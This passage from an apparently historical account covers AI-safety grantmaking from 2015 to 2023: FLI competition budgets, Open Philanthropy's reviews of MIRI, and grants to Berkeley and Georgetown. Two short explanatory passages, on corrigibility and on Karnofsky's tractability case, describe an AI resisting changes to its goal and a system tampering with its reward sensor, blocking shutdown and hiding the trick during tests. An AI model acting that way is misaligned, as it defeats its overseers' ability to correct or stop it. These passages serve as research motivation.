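Paul Christiano, also at Berkeley, received $50,000 to work on a different way of keeping AI under control. A system will be slow if a person has to approve every decision, but it may do harm if it pursues the wrong goal without supervision. Christiano proposed a system that would predict what a human operator would have decided and act on the prediction. The prediction could be wrong, or the matter could be too complex for the operator to judge well, and his project would look for ways around both problems. His proposal was a more developed answer to the dispute over tools and agents that Karnofsky had started three years earlier.

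Thomas Dietterich, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, received $200,000 to work on what he called "unknown unknowns". AI systems could already use probabilities to weigh possibilities their designers had foreseen, but they had no good way to handle unforeseen ones. Dietterich wanted algorithms that would detect unexpected changes in the world, act cautiously and ask people for help. Such a system would rule out unsafe actions before looking for the most useful one.

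The Machine Intelligence Research Institute won $250,000 for a project by Benja Fallenstein. An AI with a fixed goal normally has a reason to stop its programmers from changing that goal, because it would then achieve less of the original one. Fallenstein's team built simplified mathematical models of "corrigible" agents, which lack this incentive. In 2012 Karnofsky had complained that the institute had few impressive endorsements. It had now passed a review by outside academics, though only for this one project.

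Heather Roff of the University of Denver received $136,918 to study autonomous weapons. Several governments had said that such weapons must remain under "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what that meant. Roff planned to define the term and to publish a dataset showing how existing weapons use automation. This was useful work on a serious problem, but most of it falls outside AI-risk research in the narrow sense. The same is true of a Stanford study of tax policy in an automated economy and a Michigan project on how trading algorithms might destabilise financial markets.

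Bostrom received by far the largest award, $1.5 million, or 22 per cent of all the money, for a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre on AI policy. This was the top of the approximate range the call had given for centres. The centre would study, in advance, what governments and companies could do about AI that exceeded human abilities. Bostrom's proposal gave nuclear fission as an example of a technology for which policy had come too late. The grant went to two existing organisations, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Oxford expected the grant to make the Future of Humanity Institute the largest institute in the world working on the long-term prospect of smarter-than-human machines (University of Oxford, *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research*, 2015).

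The competition brought senior computer scientists into AI-risk research, but it also supported the small group already working in it. Tallinn had co-founded both the body running the competition and one of the two organisations that shared its largest grant, and he had long supported the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Outside review made these overlaps less troubling than they would have been in a private gift, but did not remove them.

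### How the rules shaped the grants

Open Philanthropy, in describing its own contribution, explained that Musk's money came with two limits. The first round could use only $6 million of his $10 million, and it had to spend that money at $2 million a year for three years. All the projects were due to start at about the same time, and they generally asked for equal amounts each year, so every project shorter than three years left some of the later years' money unused.

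Suppose, to take invented figures, that the panel chose three-year projects costing $1.4 million a year and one-year projects costing $600,000.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's money available | $2.0m | $2.0m | $2.0m | $6.0m |
| Three-year projects | $1.4m | $1.4m | $1.4m | $4.2m |
| One-year projects | $0.6m | – | – | $0.6m |
| Left over | – | $0.6m | $0.6m | $1.2m |

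The first year's budget is full, so the panel cannot accept any more projects that start in September 2015, but $1.2 million remains unassigned in years two and three. In general, if one-year projects cost *a* per year, two-year projects cost *b* per year, and the first year is fully spent, then 2*a* + *b* is left over. The panel could have used the whole $6 million only by rejecting every project shorter than three years.

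Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 solved this because it could pay for the short projects. In the example, $600,000 of it would cover the one-year projects, which would free $600,000 of Musk's money in each of the three years, enough for another $1.8 million of three-year projects. A $600,000 gift would therefore raise the total value of the research from $4.8 million to $6.6 million. The rest of Open Philanthropy's money could pay for more short projects.

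Howie Lempel, the Open Philanthropy programme officer who handled the grant, also helped to redesign about ten budgets, in some cases spreading one or two years of funding over a longer period. For example, a one-year project at $90,000 could become a three-year project at $30,000 a year. Many applicants accepted such changes, though a researcher who had planned to hire someone full-time for a year might have found them awkward.

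The two donors together made $7,186,000 available for the round, about $480,000 more than the listed awards total. Some of that money may have gone unused because of the timetable, but fees and the cost of reviewing the proposals could also explain the difference.

The institute allowed no more than 15 per cent for overheads, the share of a grant that a university keeps for buildings and administration. US universities often charge federal agencies 50 per cent or more on top of a project's direct costs. The low limit left more of the money for research, but some applicants didn't know whether or when they were supposed to negotiate with their universities.

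The advice on budgets did more damage. The call had described project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000, but after the first round the institute told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. This was the view of its expert reviewers, and smaller grants allowed it to fund more people. But the finalists still had to write proposals of up to 15 pages, and some wondered whether the money was worth the effort. Several told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of dropping out. Those applicants stayed in, but some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the two rounds.

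The advice seems to have affected the awards too. Ten of the 32 research grants were below $100,000, the bottom of the advertised range, and four were between $98,400 and $100,000. Grants of this size could matter a great deal to a small group, but they gave a professor with a large laboratory little incentive to change direction. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that her $49,310 grant, with $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute, would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016.

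Open Philanthropy suspected that this was one reason why *deep learning*, the training of neural networks with many layers, was poorly represented in the field's first public competition. The method was already transforming AI in 2015 and now underlies nearly all of the most capable systems. Only two of the 37 project summaries have it as their main subject. Fuxin Li of Georgia Tech received $121,642 to find out when a deep network's predictions were likely to be wrong, and Kaj Sotala received $20,000 to study whether such networks could learn moral concepts in the way people do. Together they received about 2 per cent of the money. Open Philanthropy did not get to ask the applicants who withdrew why they had done so, so budgets are only a plausible explanation. Good deep-learning researchers could also easily find money elsewhere.

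### Why Open Philanthropy joined in

Open Philanthropy followed the competition closely from the beginning. Lempel read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, an Open Philanthropy adviser who also joined the review panel. Around May, Open Philanthropy told the institute to expect at least $1 million. At the panel's meeting in June, it settled on a sum that would pay for every proposal in the panel's strongest group.

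It wanted the extra research, but it also wanted the competition to go well. Talented academics who had spent weeks on an AI safety proposal might never return to the subject if the proposal was rejected for lack of money. This argument for field-building would hold even if some of the additional projects were mediocre.

The size of the gift is also evidence about how neglected the field was. Applicants had asked for $105 million, but it took only about $1.2 million on top of Musk's money to fund everything the panel considered strongest. Open Philanthropy thought the applications were good overall, but it found significantly fewer very strong ones than the institute's poll of its reviewers had suggested. At least on the terms of this competition, the field could use only a little more money than Musk had offered, far less than applicants had requested. The true shortage may have been somewhat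 greater than $1.2 million, since the small budgets had driven some strong applicants away.

The misleading estimate also pointed to conflicting incentives in the institute's relationship with Open Philanthropy. The institute was supposed to help Open Philanthropy choose good projects, which called for frankness about weak ones, but it was also asking Open Philanthropy for money and so had a reason to make the proposals look good. Open Philanthropy felt that the institute had sometimes failed to draw its attention to problems. It also admitted its own mistake, a misunderstanding over the press release, and concluded that in a future competition, people from the academic field should check messages to applicants before they went out.

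### The review of April 2017

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), published a year and a half after the projects began, assesses the results of the grant. Most of the judgements are those of Lempel and Dewey. Dewey had helped to run the competition and had since become Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, so he was partly assessing his own work. The update is surprisingly candid, given that Dewey was involved and that the institute's staff read the text before publication.

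The institute reported that the grants had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers and that grantees had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. These figures are hard to interpret because academics write papers and attend workshops anyway, and nobody knows how many of the 43 papers would have appeared without the grants. Open Philanthropy used the figures only as a rough sign of how many researchers had come across ideas about AI safety. It also thought its own effect on them was probably small, because the competition would have gone ahead without it.

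Dewey and Lempel sorted most of the projects by how promising they looked, but avoided naming them so as not to harm anyone's reputation.

| Projects | Open Philanthropy's judgement |
|---|---|
| 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow |
| 9 | Promising enough that it might have funded them itself, and unlikely to have happened without the competition |
| 6 | Policy and strategy projects that it would probably not have funded, some of which might have happened anyway |
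| 8 | Grants within the effective altruism community, somewhat likely to have led to similar work anyway |
| 2 | Grants to the Center for Applied Rationality and its summer programme, both of which it later funded separately |

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Many of them were already worried about AI, so Open Philanthropy expected those eight recipients to do much the same work regardless.

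The groups cover 29 projects, so if none of them overlap, eight projects received no verdict. Thirteen of the 37, or about a third, fell into the top two groups. The nine are the only projects that Open Philanthropy clearly described as both good and probably dependent on the competition. It had not examined any project in depth and had little confidence in the sorting. Even so, a third is a respectable result for a first attempt in a field with hardly any established researchers. It also means that the donors probably got much less new AI-risk research than the $7 million total suggests.

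One reviewer, Amodei, had a lot of influence. He argued for 11 first-round proposals that seemed likely to fail, and ten of them went through to the second round. Four won grants, the panel rejected four more, and the other two either failed or withdrew. Open Philanthropy took the four successes as a sign that Amodei's judgement had been good, but they are weaker evidence of that if he also had a say in the final decisions, as his place on the panel suggests. The episode also shows how uncertain the first round was, since one reviewer could change the fate of more than a tenth of the eventual winners.

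About eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding line when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. It judged from their first-year reports that six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than it expected. Quality apparently did not drop steeply just below the line, which supports Open Philanthropy's view that $6 million had been slightly too little.

The gift of $1,186,000 works out to about $148,000 for each of these eight additional projects. That is almost exactly the average research grant in the competition, as one would expect if the money had simply funded eight more ordinary projects.

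The true cost could easily be higher or lower. Without the gift, the panel might have trimmed other budgets to fund some of the eight. If it had funded four of them, the gift would have added only four projects, at about $297,000 each, although part of that money would have gone towards larger grants for everyone else. Open Philanthropy also thought it fairly likely that some projects would have found another funder. But its gift may have allowed the use of some of Musk's money that the yearly limit would otherwise have held back, in which case each additional project cost it less. The calculation also leaves out staff time. Lempel believed that taking part had been worth the money, but he was less sure that it had been worth the substantial time he spent.

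Two years after the call for proposals, Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that researchers might mention AI safety in their proposals and then carry on with what they would have done anyway. The institute had foreseen this. In its call, *An International Request for Proposals*, an imaginary applicant asks whether he can repackage his usual research to fit. The institute replied that it would refuse such "fishing for money", and would not renew a grant if it had funded one by mistake.

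The call gave no examples, and the distinction is hard to draw in practice. André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon received $200,000 to extend KeYmaera, a program he had already used to check the safety of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, to handle systems containing more AI. He was open about building on this earlier work, and the extension may have been the sort of first step requested in the call. It was also a natural next stage of his existing research. Neither a reviewer reading 15 pages nor a funder reading a yearly report can tell whether the grant caused the work.

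The competition had effects beyond its own grants, although Open Philanthropy wasn't sure how many to credit to it. Jacob Steinhardt, one of its advisers, used grant money to support a workshop at a major machine-learning conference in 2016. Press coverage of AI risk seemed to have become more accurate and sympathetic. Russell had also persuaded the National Science Foundation to use similar language in its own call for proposals.

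Other problems were more mundane but probably mattered more to the grantees. Many of the projects that Open Philanthropy credited to its own involvement lasted three years on about $60,000 a year, which it thought was less than one graduate student cost. Pressure to request small amounts and the stretching of short budgets would both have lowered that figure. The institute also funded multi-year projects through a series of one-year grants. It had hoped to move money each year towards the projects doing best, but grantees found it hard to plan or hire when they couldn't count on the next payment.

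### The rest of Musk's $10 million

In July 2015 the institute said it would spend the remaining $4 million of Musk's pledge on the areas that turned out to be most promising. It opened a second competition in December 2017. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) said that many more institutions and funders had entered AI safety by then, but that most of them worked on immediate problems. The new round was therefore limited to research relevant to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform people at every cognitive task. This was much closer to AI-risk research in the narrow sense than the 2015 call had been.

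According to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), 181 teams applied for a total of $47 million. Ten of them shared $2 million. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, then at Yale, received $276,000 for a programme on the governance of AI, and Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University received the same amount for a mathematical study of how to control a universal AI. Two winners from 2015, Owain Evans at Oxford and Stefano Ermon at Stanford, won again. The institute kept the 15 per cent limit on overheads and the warning about fishing for money, but lowered the advertised grant range to $50,000 to $400,000.

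Conn (2018) reports in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* that both rounds were funded from the original pledge. Together they account for at most $8 million of the $10 million, and it is unclear what happened to the rest. Citing a tax filing, Alexander (2022) reports in *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* that Musk's foundation gave the institute another $4 million in 2021, about 2.5 per cent of its gifts to non-profits that year. The report does not connect this gift to the 2015 pledge. Musk had meanwhile put far more money into OpenAI, which was itself building advanced AI, than into the open competitions.

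## A foundation programme: Open Philanthropy from 2015 to 2023

Open Philanthropy supplied about a sixth of the money for the 2015 competition, which the Future of Life Institute ran. In 2016 Open Philanthropy began building its own programme, with staff and technical advisers to find and judge grants. Most of the money came from Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Tuna. Karnofsky, who led the work, had argued in 2012 that donors would do better not to fund the Singularity Institute. By the end of 2020 Open Philanthropy had awarded the institute, by then called MIRI, $14.6 million, about nine times the Thiel Foundation's listed total.

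### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky gave his own account in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had met supporters of the Singularity Institute in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, and had accepted the basic logic of their case, that very powerful AI seemed possible and there was no reason to assume it would share human values. But he expected the computer scientists who knew most about the danger to be worried if it were real. They weren't, so he thought they probably had a strong counterargument they had never bothered to write down. By 2012 his best guess was that this counterargument involved the difference between tools and agents.

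In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in AI. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the institute's questions, or afraid of looking unserious, and had no particular reason for dismissing the risk.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* tested Karnofsky's theory in 2014. Karnofsky had skimmed the book before it came out and thought it made much the same argument as the institute, only more carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead it received a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell publicly agreed that there was a problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and none of the AI researchers he read used anything like his argument about tools. Friends in the field told him that many of Bostrom's points were new to their colleagues. After the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015, he concluded that the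 hidden counterargument did not exist. He did not treat the open letter as an endorsement of Bostrom, because its wording was broad.

Progress in AI had also weakened Karnofsky's case for tools. *Reinforcement learning* trains a system by rewarding it for the results of its actions, which may make a good agent easier to build than a good tool. Karnofsky had assumed that people would usually be able to see how a program reached its advice, but he no longer thought this likely because deep neural networks are very hard to inspect.

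He changed his mind after his prediction about how researchers would react to a book proved wrong. He now thought that AI risk had no experts in the usual sense. The subject mixed technical and social questions that belonged to no branch of computer science, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. This was awkward for a grantmaker, because if no outside field has the relevant experts, the people best able to advise on grants are often the people who would receive them.

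Michael Vassar, later the Singularity Institute's president, and the researcher Carl Shulman were among the first to tell Karnofsky about AI risk. At the time he thought their circle had many interesting ideas but few achievements. By 2016 he considered the effective altruism movement, which had grown partly out of that circle, the closest thing Open Philanthropy had to a peer group, and he praised Shulman's reasoning in particular. Karnofsky shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford before joining Open Philanthropy. He thought his social circle had played a relatively minor part in changing his mind.

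Outsiders can't check that, but his essay does show how two of his opinions supported each other. The growing acceptance of AI risk raised his opinion of the community that had spotted it early, which made him readier to trust its arguments about AI.

The overlap extended to the people who worked on the grants. Dewey, who came from the Future of Life Institute, had also worked for the Future of Humanity Institute and been a research associate at MIRI. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser, had collaborated with MIRI. Muehlhauser, who had answered Karnofsky's criticism for the Singularity Institute in 2012, later ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy.

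Karnofsky attributed his change of view mainly to new evidence, and he could find no logical blunder in his 2012 position. He also wrote that others had learned more than he had with similar effort, and that his new views might be as flawed as his old ones.

### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Open Philanthropy chose its causes by three criteria. *Importance* is how much is at stake, *neglectedness* is how little others are doing about it, and *tractability* is how much additional money and work could help. Karnofsky applied these criteria to AI on Open Philanthropy's blog in May 2016 and announced that the subject would be a major priority that year.

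His case for importance rested on *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 10 per cent or more, with moderate confidence, and was much surer that the chance was at least 1 per cent. He expected the results to be good on the whole, but thought people could cause a global catastrophe by misusing the technology or accidentally losing control of it. His impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, partly because people would take precautions.

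The 20-year window mattered because philanthropy is slow. If Karnofsky had thought there was almost no chance of transformative AI by 2036, he would still have wanted to work on the problem, but less urgently. Berger and Oehlsen, who later helped lead the organisation, write in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that the 10 per cent forecast felt very bold in 2016. They add that some of the organisation's early views on AI progress now look accurate or even conservative.

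In 2015 Karnofsky had worried that AI risk was no longer neglected, because the events that had persuaded him, including Musk's gift, might have persuaded other donors too. A year later he was reassured, because Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale. Some government funders were interested but seemed heavily constrained. Only a few organisations worked specifically on the risk. Most of them had ties to effective altruism, and their staff rarely had much experience of mainstream machine learning.

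This judgement concerns the narrow field of AI-risk research. Karnofsky knew that AI research as a whole was large and growing. He also acknowledged that several well-funded laboratories had expressed interest in reducing the risks and might do all the useful work themselves, which would make his programme unnecessary.

Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. Transformative AI might be more than a century away, and it might work so differently from the systems of 2016 that research on those systems would be wasted. His forecast partly reduced this concern, because transformative AI was more likely to resemble existing systems if it came within 20 years, and that scenario worried him most.

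He had also learned from researchers about problems that people could start on immediately. For example, DeepMind had trained a program to play Atari games by rewarding it with the score. A much more capable system, acting in the real world, might discover that it could get the highest possible reward by tampering with the sensor that measures the reward and then preventing anyone from switching the system off. This would satisfy the objective its designers had set. The system might also pass every test beforehand, because it would not find the trick until it was capable enough and knew enough about the world. Researchers could look for training methods that avoid this failure before any system was capable of it.

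Karnofsky's other answer was that early research would help build the field. Even if it came to nothing, more people with technical skills would have thought about the problem. This is plausible, but it makes the tractability test very hard to fail, since useless research can still count as training. He did add that the field would grow best if the people he supported were doing good and plausibly useful work.

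Before publishing, Open Philanthropy sought out critics by asking 35 AI researchers it did not know well for a conversation, and 25 agreed. About three-quarters of these were tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories. Most of the 25 were broadly supportive, though few had thought much about the subject. Karnofsky found this slightly encouraging. But several prominent researchers he suspected were highly sceptical had declined to talk, so those who agreed were probably more supportive than the field as a whole.

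His reservations included the danger of an "echo chamber" and the possibility that catastrophic accidents would be fairly easy to prevent. He also warned that money could do harm. Publicity about AI risk had already led to some inaccurate reporting, and more publicity might bring premature regulation or turn researchers against the subject.

### Hits-based giving

A month earlier, Karnofsky had described the general approach behind this decision in a post for Open Philanthropy. *Hits-based giving* means accepting that most grants will fail in the hope that a few will succeed on a large enough scale to make up for the rest. He compared two imaginary grants of $1 million, one certain to prevent 500 deaths and the other with a 90 per cent chance of doing nothing and a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000. Each prevents 500 deaths on average, so a donor who cares only about the average should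 value them equally. Karnofsky suspected that much of the best philanthropy looked like the risky grant.

Karnofsky's evidence was historical. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for agricultural research that led to the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving over a billion lives. Katharine McCormick alone funded crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors spent heavily on changing how American lawyers think, with no way of knowing whether it would work. Karnofsky admitted that it is easy to overlook the failures when looking at such successes, but argued that these donors belonged to a short list of prominent philanthropists in their areas rather than being lucky winners from a huge crowd.

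In 2012 Holden Karnofsky had refused to support the Singularity Institute because of a minuscule chance of an enormous payoff, reasoning he rejected as "Pascal's Mugging". Hits-based giving is different in principle, because it backs projects with chances of success like one in ten. His AI forecast gave a 10 per cent chance that the technology would arrive within 20 years, but the chance that a particular grant will help prevent a catastrophe must be much smaller, and nobody knows how to estimate it well. In practice, grantmakers have to use their own judgement to tell a good long shot from a Pascal's Mugging.

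A hits-based donor also learns very little from failure, so it could follow a bad strategy for years without finding out. If each grant has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, ten in a row will fail 35 per cent of the time (0.9 to the power of 10), and twenty in a row will fail 12 per cent of the time.

Karnofsky drew uncomfortable conclusions from the approach. Open Philanthropy would not insist on strong evidence, defer to experts or expect to justify every grant fully in writing. It would keep the number of decision-makers small, because he thought compromises among many people seldom produce extraordinary results. He and Tuna had to approve each grant, but he wanted the staff member who knew a subject best to eventually make most of the decisions.

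He also refused to bar friends from advising him or applying for money. He valued their opinions most because they shared his values, and excluding them might mean missing one of the few grants that mattered. Instead, staff would disclose their relationships to the decision-makers, seek out opposing views and consult colleagues without such ties. In August 2017, Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about its staff's personal relationships with the organisations it funded. The safeguards may have continued internally, but readers of a grant page could no longer judge them.

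Karnofsky's defence is somewhat persuasive in a field with so few people. It is also very close to the freedom from accountability that Reich tries to justify with his discovery argument.

### The review of MIRI

Open Philanthropy had long known MIRI when it made its first grant to the organisation, $500,000 in August 2016. MIRI (2016) called the grant the largest in its history. Open Philanthropy made it "despite our strong reservations about MIRI's research", after a review far more thorough than any that Thiel or Tallinn is known to have requested.

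Most of that research belonged to an agenda called *agent foundations*, a mathematical theory of how a highly reliable AI should reason. One of its problems is how a machine can sensibly assign probabilities to statements that are either true or false but take too much computing to check. The machine needs these probabilities because it will often have to act before it can finish the calculation.

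MIRI submitted five results that it considered among its best from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. Four of its technical advisers (Amodei, Christiano, Steinhardt and Christopher Olah) also reviewed papers. One result was still confidential, so only Christiano and Dewey assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

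The reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but mostly unimpressive, with the clear exception of a paper on getting a proof-checking system to reason about itself. Open Philanthropy summed up the advisers' view by comparing the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers also agreed strongly that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came within 20 years through deep learning. This was a serious problem, since the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was Karnofsky's main reason for treating the cause as urgent.

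MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed, whether or not it had made real progress, because they would need far more discussion than they had time for. This prediction made a bad review almost uninformative, but it may have been true. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longer than the other advisers, was also the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

Open Philanthropy chose to give MIRI $500,000 rather than $1.5 million a year, largely to signal that it valued MIRI without fully endorsing it. The larger amount would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers, and Open Philanthropy considered anything from nothing up to that amount defensible. Some of its reasons for the grant were unrelated to the papers under review. MIRI had described the problem of giving machines human values in depth as early as 2001, had inspired other people to work on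 it, and added an unusually pessimistic outlook to a small field. MIRI's staff had also given a lot of time to the review, and Open Philanthropy thought they deserved something for that.

The write-up describes MIRI's communication as idiosyncratic and undiplomatic, and says this had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI risk or afraid of being associated with it. By this account, MIRI, one of the field's founders, had helped create the neglect that donors were now trying to correct.

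In 2016 Open Philanthropy had expected to reassess MIRI in depth after two years. Instead, in October 2017, 14 months after the first grant, it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, to cover about half of MIRI's budget. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, the main new evidence was one very positive review, by a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation, of MIRI's work on *logical induction*, a method for the probability problem. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field by then, so a large one to MIRI would look like a weaker endorsement than before. Its advisers were still sceptical on balance.

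One enthusiast's support therefore outweighed the doubts of several others. Hits-based giving allows this because a project that one excellent judge loves may be more likely to be extraordinary than one that everybody finds acceptable. Open Philanthropy granted another $2,652,500 over two years in 2019, leaving that decision to a committee on effective altruism grants, and $7,703,750 in 2020.

### Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley

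Also in August 2016, Open Philanthropy gave the University of California, Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI under Stuart Russell. This was more than ten times its grant to MIRI. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, lists the same amount and date.

Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* gives field-building as the main reason for the grant. A well-funded centre at a leading university would give curious researchers somewhere to learn about AI safety and could help establish the subject as a normal part of computer science. Open Philanthropy's study of how earlier donors had built new fields suggested that they very often funded academic centres. It also considered Russell more focused on the risks it worried about than any comparably senior academic that it knew of. He had co-written one of the most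 widely used AI textbooks, so computer scientists could hardly dismiss him as an outsider.

The case that a grant funded something that would not otherwise have happened is stronger here than for most grants in the field. Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. Most of this money was committed or soon would be, and Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a centre without substantial new funding. But he had also applied to the US National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy didn't wait for the result, because the decision was months away and few applicants succeed. If the application had succeeded, public money might have paid for something similar a year or so later.

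Open Philanthropy also recorded a 50 per cent chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. A forecast like this lets a funder check its own judgement, although reputation among its own advisers is a lenient measure of success.

A renewal in January 2021 provided $11,955,246 over another five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. Open Philanthropy also paid a publicity firm $17,000 to help promote Russell's book *Human Compatible*.

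### Policy grants and the Georgetown think tank

Policy was harder to fund because Open Philanthropy often did not know which policies would help. Muehlhauser explained why in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020). Tighter regulation in the US and Europe might prevent a catastrophe, or it might let countries with lower safety standards take the lead in AI. Faster AI progress might help if the resulting economic growth made politics more cooperative, or it might leave too little time to prepare.

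He called this *sign uncertainty*, because nobody knows whether the result will be positive or negative. He illustrated it with two grants of $1 million. One has a 60 per cent chance of doing nothing and a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit, so its expected benefit is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, at a cost of $25,000 per unit. The other has the same chance of success, but also a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected benefit is 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units, at a cost of $50,000 per unit. A hits-based donor can tolerate many grants that achieve nothing, but harmful grants quickly cancel out the gains from successful ones.

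Muehlhauser responded by favouring research into which policies would help, training for people who might work on them, and advice to governments. His model was a task force on the security of Soviet nuclear weapons, which the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded in 1991 as the Soviet Union collapsed. Its report impressed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who got a law passed to pay for securing and dismantling the weapons. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. This is close to what Reich wants from a foundation, with private money paying for a report and elected politicians deciding what to do about it.

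Open Philanthropy's biggest similar effort was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. In January 2019, Open Philanthropy awarded the university $55 million over five years to launch the centre. Georgetown's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* confirms the sum.

Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains why it supported the centre. Open Philanthropy expected officials to face growing demands to act on AI, and thought many of those responsible for national security cared too much about technological superiority. A country ahead of its rivals can still have an accident or stumble into an arms race. The centre's director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency, and Open Philanthropy believed he also shared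 its interest in doing as much good as possible. It considered that combination unique, and said it would have to reconsider its support if he left.

Open Philanthropy still worried that heavy government involvement in AI could be premature and harmful, and that the centre might encourage it. But it trusted Matheny's team to be careful. The team's director of strategy, Helen Toner, was a former Open Philanthropy research analyst.

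The centre received another $8 million in January 2021, which Open Philanthropy described as an addition to the original support. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* records a further $38.92 million over three years, which brought the total to nearly $102 million.

These grants make it harder to count the money that went to AI-risk research. Open Philanthropy gave them to reduce catastrophic risk, but the centre's remit was national security and emerging technology in general. Some work within that remit, such as a report on another country's technology industry, may have little to do with preventing an AI catastrophe. Muehlhauser did not require his grantees to share his concern about transformative AI, as long as their work had a decent chance of improving the outcome.

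The foundation's attitude to publicity and regulation changed over these years. In 2016 Karnofsky thought that regulating AI was probably unhelpful for the time being, and offered to consider funding institutions that might argue against it. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* counts the Center for AI Safety's headline-making statement on extinction among its grantees' achievements, together with contributions to the UK's AI Safety Summit and the US executive order on AI. AI had become far more capable in between, so this isn't necessarily inconsistent. But the earlier warnings about sign uncertainty apply to these successes too, because getting governments to act is an achievement only if what they do makes people safer.

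### Later grants and yearly spending

The table lists the main awards to the three organisations that Open Philanthropy funded most visibly in the programme's early years. It leaves out a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017.

| Award date | Recipient | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | 1 year |
| August 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI | $5,555,550 | 5 years |
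| October 2017 | MIRI | $3,750,000 | 3 years |
| January 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology | $55,000,000 | 5 years |
| 2019 | MIRI | $2,652,500 | 2 years |
| 2020 | MIRI | $7,703,750 | 2 years |
| January 2021 | Center for Human-Compatible AI | $11,955,246 | 5 years |
| January 2021 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology | $8,000,000 | Not stated |
| August 2021 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology | $38,920,000 | 3 years |

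These awards total about $134 million, of which the Georgetown centre received about three-quarters. The programme began with concerns about machines tampering with their own rewards, but its largest sums went to policy analysis.

Smaller grants supported people at the start of their careers. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, a scheme for doctoral students in AI, lists $2.325 million for its 2019 class, $2.3 million for 2020, $1 million for 2021 and $1.84 million for 2022. Open Philanthropy also gave $709,567 to extend a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors. It paid for policy fellowships and later shared the cost of a research programme with the National Science Foundation.

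By 2023 the programme was supporting a wider range of technical and research groups. The Center for AI Safety received $4 million that April, a month before it published its statement on AI risk. Epoch, which studies trends in AI progress, received $6.9 million the same month. In November EleutherAI, a group that builds and studies open language models, received $2.6 million for *interpretability*, research into how models work internally.

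The grants database records the whole of a multi-year grant on the date of the award, so its yearly totals can mislead. The Georgetown funding added at least $55 million to the 2019 total, although the centre had five years to spend it, an average of $11 million a year. The three organisations and the student fellowships account for about $60 million in 2019, $10 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021. The total fell in 2020 because the programme made no award of Georgetown's size that year, not because the programme itself shrank.

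Open Philanthropy's AI awards were much smaller in the first two years than in 2023, when they came to about $46 million. Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) put the total by October 2016 at around $7.5 million. The 2015 contribution to the Future of Life Institute, the first MIRI grant and the Berkeley centre account for $7.24 million of this.

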